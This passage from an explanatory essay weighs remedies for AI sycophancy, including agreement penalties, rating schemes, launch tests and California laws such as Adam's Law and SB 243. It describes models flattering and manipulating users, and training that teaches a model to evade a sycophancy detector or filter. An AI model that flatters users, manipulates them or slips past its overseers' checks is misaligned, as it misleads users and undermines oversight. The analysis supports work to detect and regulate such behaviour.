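Shapira and colleagues suggest three ways to detect agreement: an AI judge, a small model trained for the task, or a probe that reads it from the chat model's internal activity. They warn that detection is difficult because people often imply their beliefs, and because it is hard to tell a neutral answer from mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem when their model learned new bad behavior that got past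 their filter.

If a developer mistakes true beliefs for false ones and penalizes agreement with them, the model could end up often contradicting users who are right. Suppose the model initially agrees with a correct user 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.2 and β = 10, training would reduce agreement to about 55%, assuming the reward model had no preference either way.

Some evidence suggests that the basic idea works. Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and picking the highest-scoring of several answers. But Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their own version of the penalty. They say that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the more important question is whether developers can do it without losing the other benefits of preference-based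 training.

### Thumbs ratings and delayed ratings

A simpler remedy is to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. This would remove one way for users' taste for flattery to enter training, but paid raters and AI judges can have similar biases. It could also throw away useful information, since users often notice mistakes that AI judges miss.

A compromise would be to treat a thumbs-down as a reason to investigate. A person or program would check whether the answer was wrong and, if it was, the developer would train on a corrected version. People also give a thumbs-down to unwelcome truths, and a check would catch many of those ratings before they were used to train the model to avoid such truths. The drawback is the cost of checking.

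Another option is to count the ratings people give later. In the earlier example of two versions, A had higher approval at first, but B had higher approval a month later. If a company combines the two ratings, B scores higher only when the later rating gets more than about 43% of the weight. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight could therefore leave the choice of version unchanged if the increase is too small.

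*Position* explains that developers tend to rely on immediate ratings anyway, because training comes to depend on whatever signal is plentiful. The paper also cites research in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their well-being didn't improve. If advice usually makes little difference, a company will need many follow-up answers from users to learn which version of its model gives better advice.

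### What if users find the model cold?

Less flattering models can lose approval, as GPT-5 did with some users. *Position* points out that users had also complained when the earlier model was too affirming. These may have been different users, so a single setting might not satisfy everyone.

The paper's solution is an optional mode that developers would train and test for long-term well-being. Users could ask the model to act as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

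An optional mode respects people's choices, but experience with gambling suggests that many who need it won't use it. In the Australian state of Victoria, almost everybody ignored the voluntary limits on gambling machines. Similarly, someone who mistakes flattery for honest advice has no obvious reason to ask for a coach. Making the more candid mode the default, with the option to switch it off, would reach more of these people. However, *Position* warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. A default that lectured people might therefore drive them to a competitor.

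Coldness may also be avoidable, since Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that warmth and sycophancy are separable. Developers could test this by measuring warmth and agreement separately.

### Blocking a launch

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behavior, even when users like the new version, addresses a specific failure in April 2025, when the company had no test for sycophancy.

Such a test can miss gradual drift if a company compares each new version only with the current one. Suppose the current version agrees inappropriately in 10% of test cases, and the company accepts any new version that is at most 2 percentage points worse. After five launches, the rate could reach 20% even though every version passed. A fixed maximum rate prevents this drift. It would also have exposed GG, the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, if GG was as sycophantic as Altman's complaints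 implied.

Williams and colleagues' results showed that a general sycophancy test isn't enough. A company's tests would need to vary what the model knows about the user and include long conversations. The company should also keep some tests secret from the team that trains the model, so that nobody tunes the model to pass them.

Launch tests are probably the most practical of these remedies because developers can use them without knowing whether a model's sycophancy came from thumbs ratings, memory or an AI judge's instructions. The main drawback is that a company may have to delay a version with real improvements, as OpenAI would have done if it had gone back to a version earlier than GG.

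### Who checks the companies?

A promise to block bad launches is more useful if outsiders can check it. Under Adam's Law, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize how the company evaluated each kind of harm and, if the company used only public benchmarks, explain why. This requirement would suit an update like GPT-4o's if a change in personality counts as a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update to a chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

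Independent auditors will also have to check whether companies follow the law. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on the audit's result. But the first audits aren't due until January 1, 2029, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Some companion apps may therefore escape audits for years, even though companion apps show the clearest evidence of manipulative design.

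Legislators weakened public oversight of the audits before passing the bill. Successive summaries on CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier version would have sent every audit report to the state's Attorney General, who would have published an annual report on them. Under the final law, the Attorney General receives a summary and can request the full report "for cause". Companies have to publish only a high-level summary.

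The biggest omission from Adam's Law, compared with gambling regulation, is usage data. Britain's Gambling Commission could study how play changed because companies supplied their records. Under Adam's Law, auditors mainly examine policies, controls and the company's own tests of its safeguards. A company could pass its audit while children's use of its chatbot kept rising, and the Attorney General might never see the figures. Regular anonymous data on session lengths, late-night use and return visits would help regulators notice a change, although they would need surveys to find out whether it was harmful.

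In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can demand some of this information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. With such an order, the commission can obtain internal documents that no outside researcher could. These orders are less useful for comparing versions of a model over several years, which requires the same data at regular intervals.

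### Can users sue?

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Trade groups objected that this would punish companies for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a notice due every three hours. Adam's Law partly meets this objection because it lets a child or parent sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

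That standard protects companies from frivolous claims but makes it hard to sue over wasted time or a gradual loss of friends. A family would also have to show that the violation caused the harm, which is difficult for the same reasons that researchers struggle to show it. For example, the child may have talked to the chatbot more because they were already lonely.

Public prosecutors have an easier task. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The threat of that penalty might persuade a large company to test a model for flattery before launching it, even if no individual family could prove its case.

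Lawsuits over social media suggest that plaintiffs can win by attacking a product's design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. One verdict doesn't bind other courts, and features such as autoplay are easier to isolate than a chat model's conversational style. A plaintiff's best evidence against a chatbot company might be internal records showing that it preferred a version despite warnings, as OpenAI did with HH.

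### The free speech objection

EFF objects to SB 243 on First Amendment grounds. The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that courts apply a stricter test to a restriction on speech if officials have to examine what was said to decide whether it breaks the law. Such a restriction must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means available. A rule that doesn't depend on content only has to be narrowly tailored to a significant interest.

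EFF argued that the ban on unpredictable rewards would face the stricter test. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify preventing all users, "especially adults, from experiencing chatbots in this way." The evidence on adults mostly supports that doubt, because researchers haven't established how common chatbot addiction is or whether it is a distinct condition.

If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, this distinction matters for other safeguards too. Enforcing a ban on excessive flattery means reading the praise and judging whether it was deserved, so the ban could face the stricter test even though it protects only children. Time limits and rules that turn off notifications don't depend on what the chatbot writes, so they should be easier to defend. A company could still change its own training voluntarily.

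### Would stricter rules hurt lonely users?

People who use a chatbot for comfort may have no better option, like the participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study who couldn't afford therapy. A rule that made companion chatbots worse or rarer could take away something valuable without replacing it.

This is a strong objection to time limits. Adam's Law requires companies to refer children in crisis to a helpline, but it makes no exception to the time limits for a child who is upset when the hour runs out. It also requires companies to take measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A cautious company might make its chatbot avoid all emotional conversations, including with teenagers who have no adult they can trust. Companies can also skip age checks and apply the protections for children to everyone, in which case lonely adults would lose support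 too.

The objection is weaker against rules on manipulation, because users lose no comfort when a companion stops telling them that it exists only for them and that they shouldn't leave. A supportive chatbot can do without such tactics, as Flourish did in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

Limits on use also raise a worry about paternalism, since adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like. But many people who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots have tried to cut down and failed. A limit they set themselves and can't immediately undo would serve their own wishes. In gambling, though, prompting people to set voluntary deposit limits didn't reduce their losses. Removing a manipulative message interferes less with people's choices than a limit does, and it doesn't depend on the user realizing they have a problem.

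### Writing a rule for something that keeps changing

Britain was able to require every slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds because a spin is the same kind of event on every machine. A conversation has no such standard unit, and the behavior a rule is meant to stop can take many forms. For example, a rule against replies like "don't go" would still allow an interesting question that keeps the user from leaving.

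Even the product is hard to define. SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot includes "meeting a user's social needs", and trade groups asked whether a model that conducts a practice job interview does that. The Assembly committee replied that the phrase referred to friendship, romance and family, so a practice interview wouldn't normally count. It also insisted on including general assistants, because some people form strong attachments to them. That is sensible, but it means that a model some people use only for tasks like spreadsheets may also be a companion to other users.

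The rule should depend on whether a feature was designed by hand or emerged from training. Companies design notifications, login rewards and account-deletion screens by hand, so regulators can ban specific designs and check whether they are gone. For behavior that emerges from training, a list of forbidden phrases would soon be out of date. Regulators could instead require companies to measure how often a model flatters users or tries to keep them from leaving, and set a maximum rate that applies regardless of how the model does it.

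Setting a maximum rate requires a test that predicts harm, and no such test exists yet. Until one does, regulators could require companies to publish results from existing tests and explain any increase in the rate. This rule would be weaker, but it would let outsiders see whether a model had become more manipulative after an update, and it would produce some of the data needed to set a sensible limit later.
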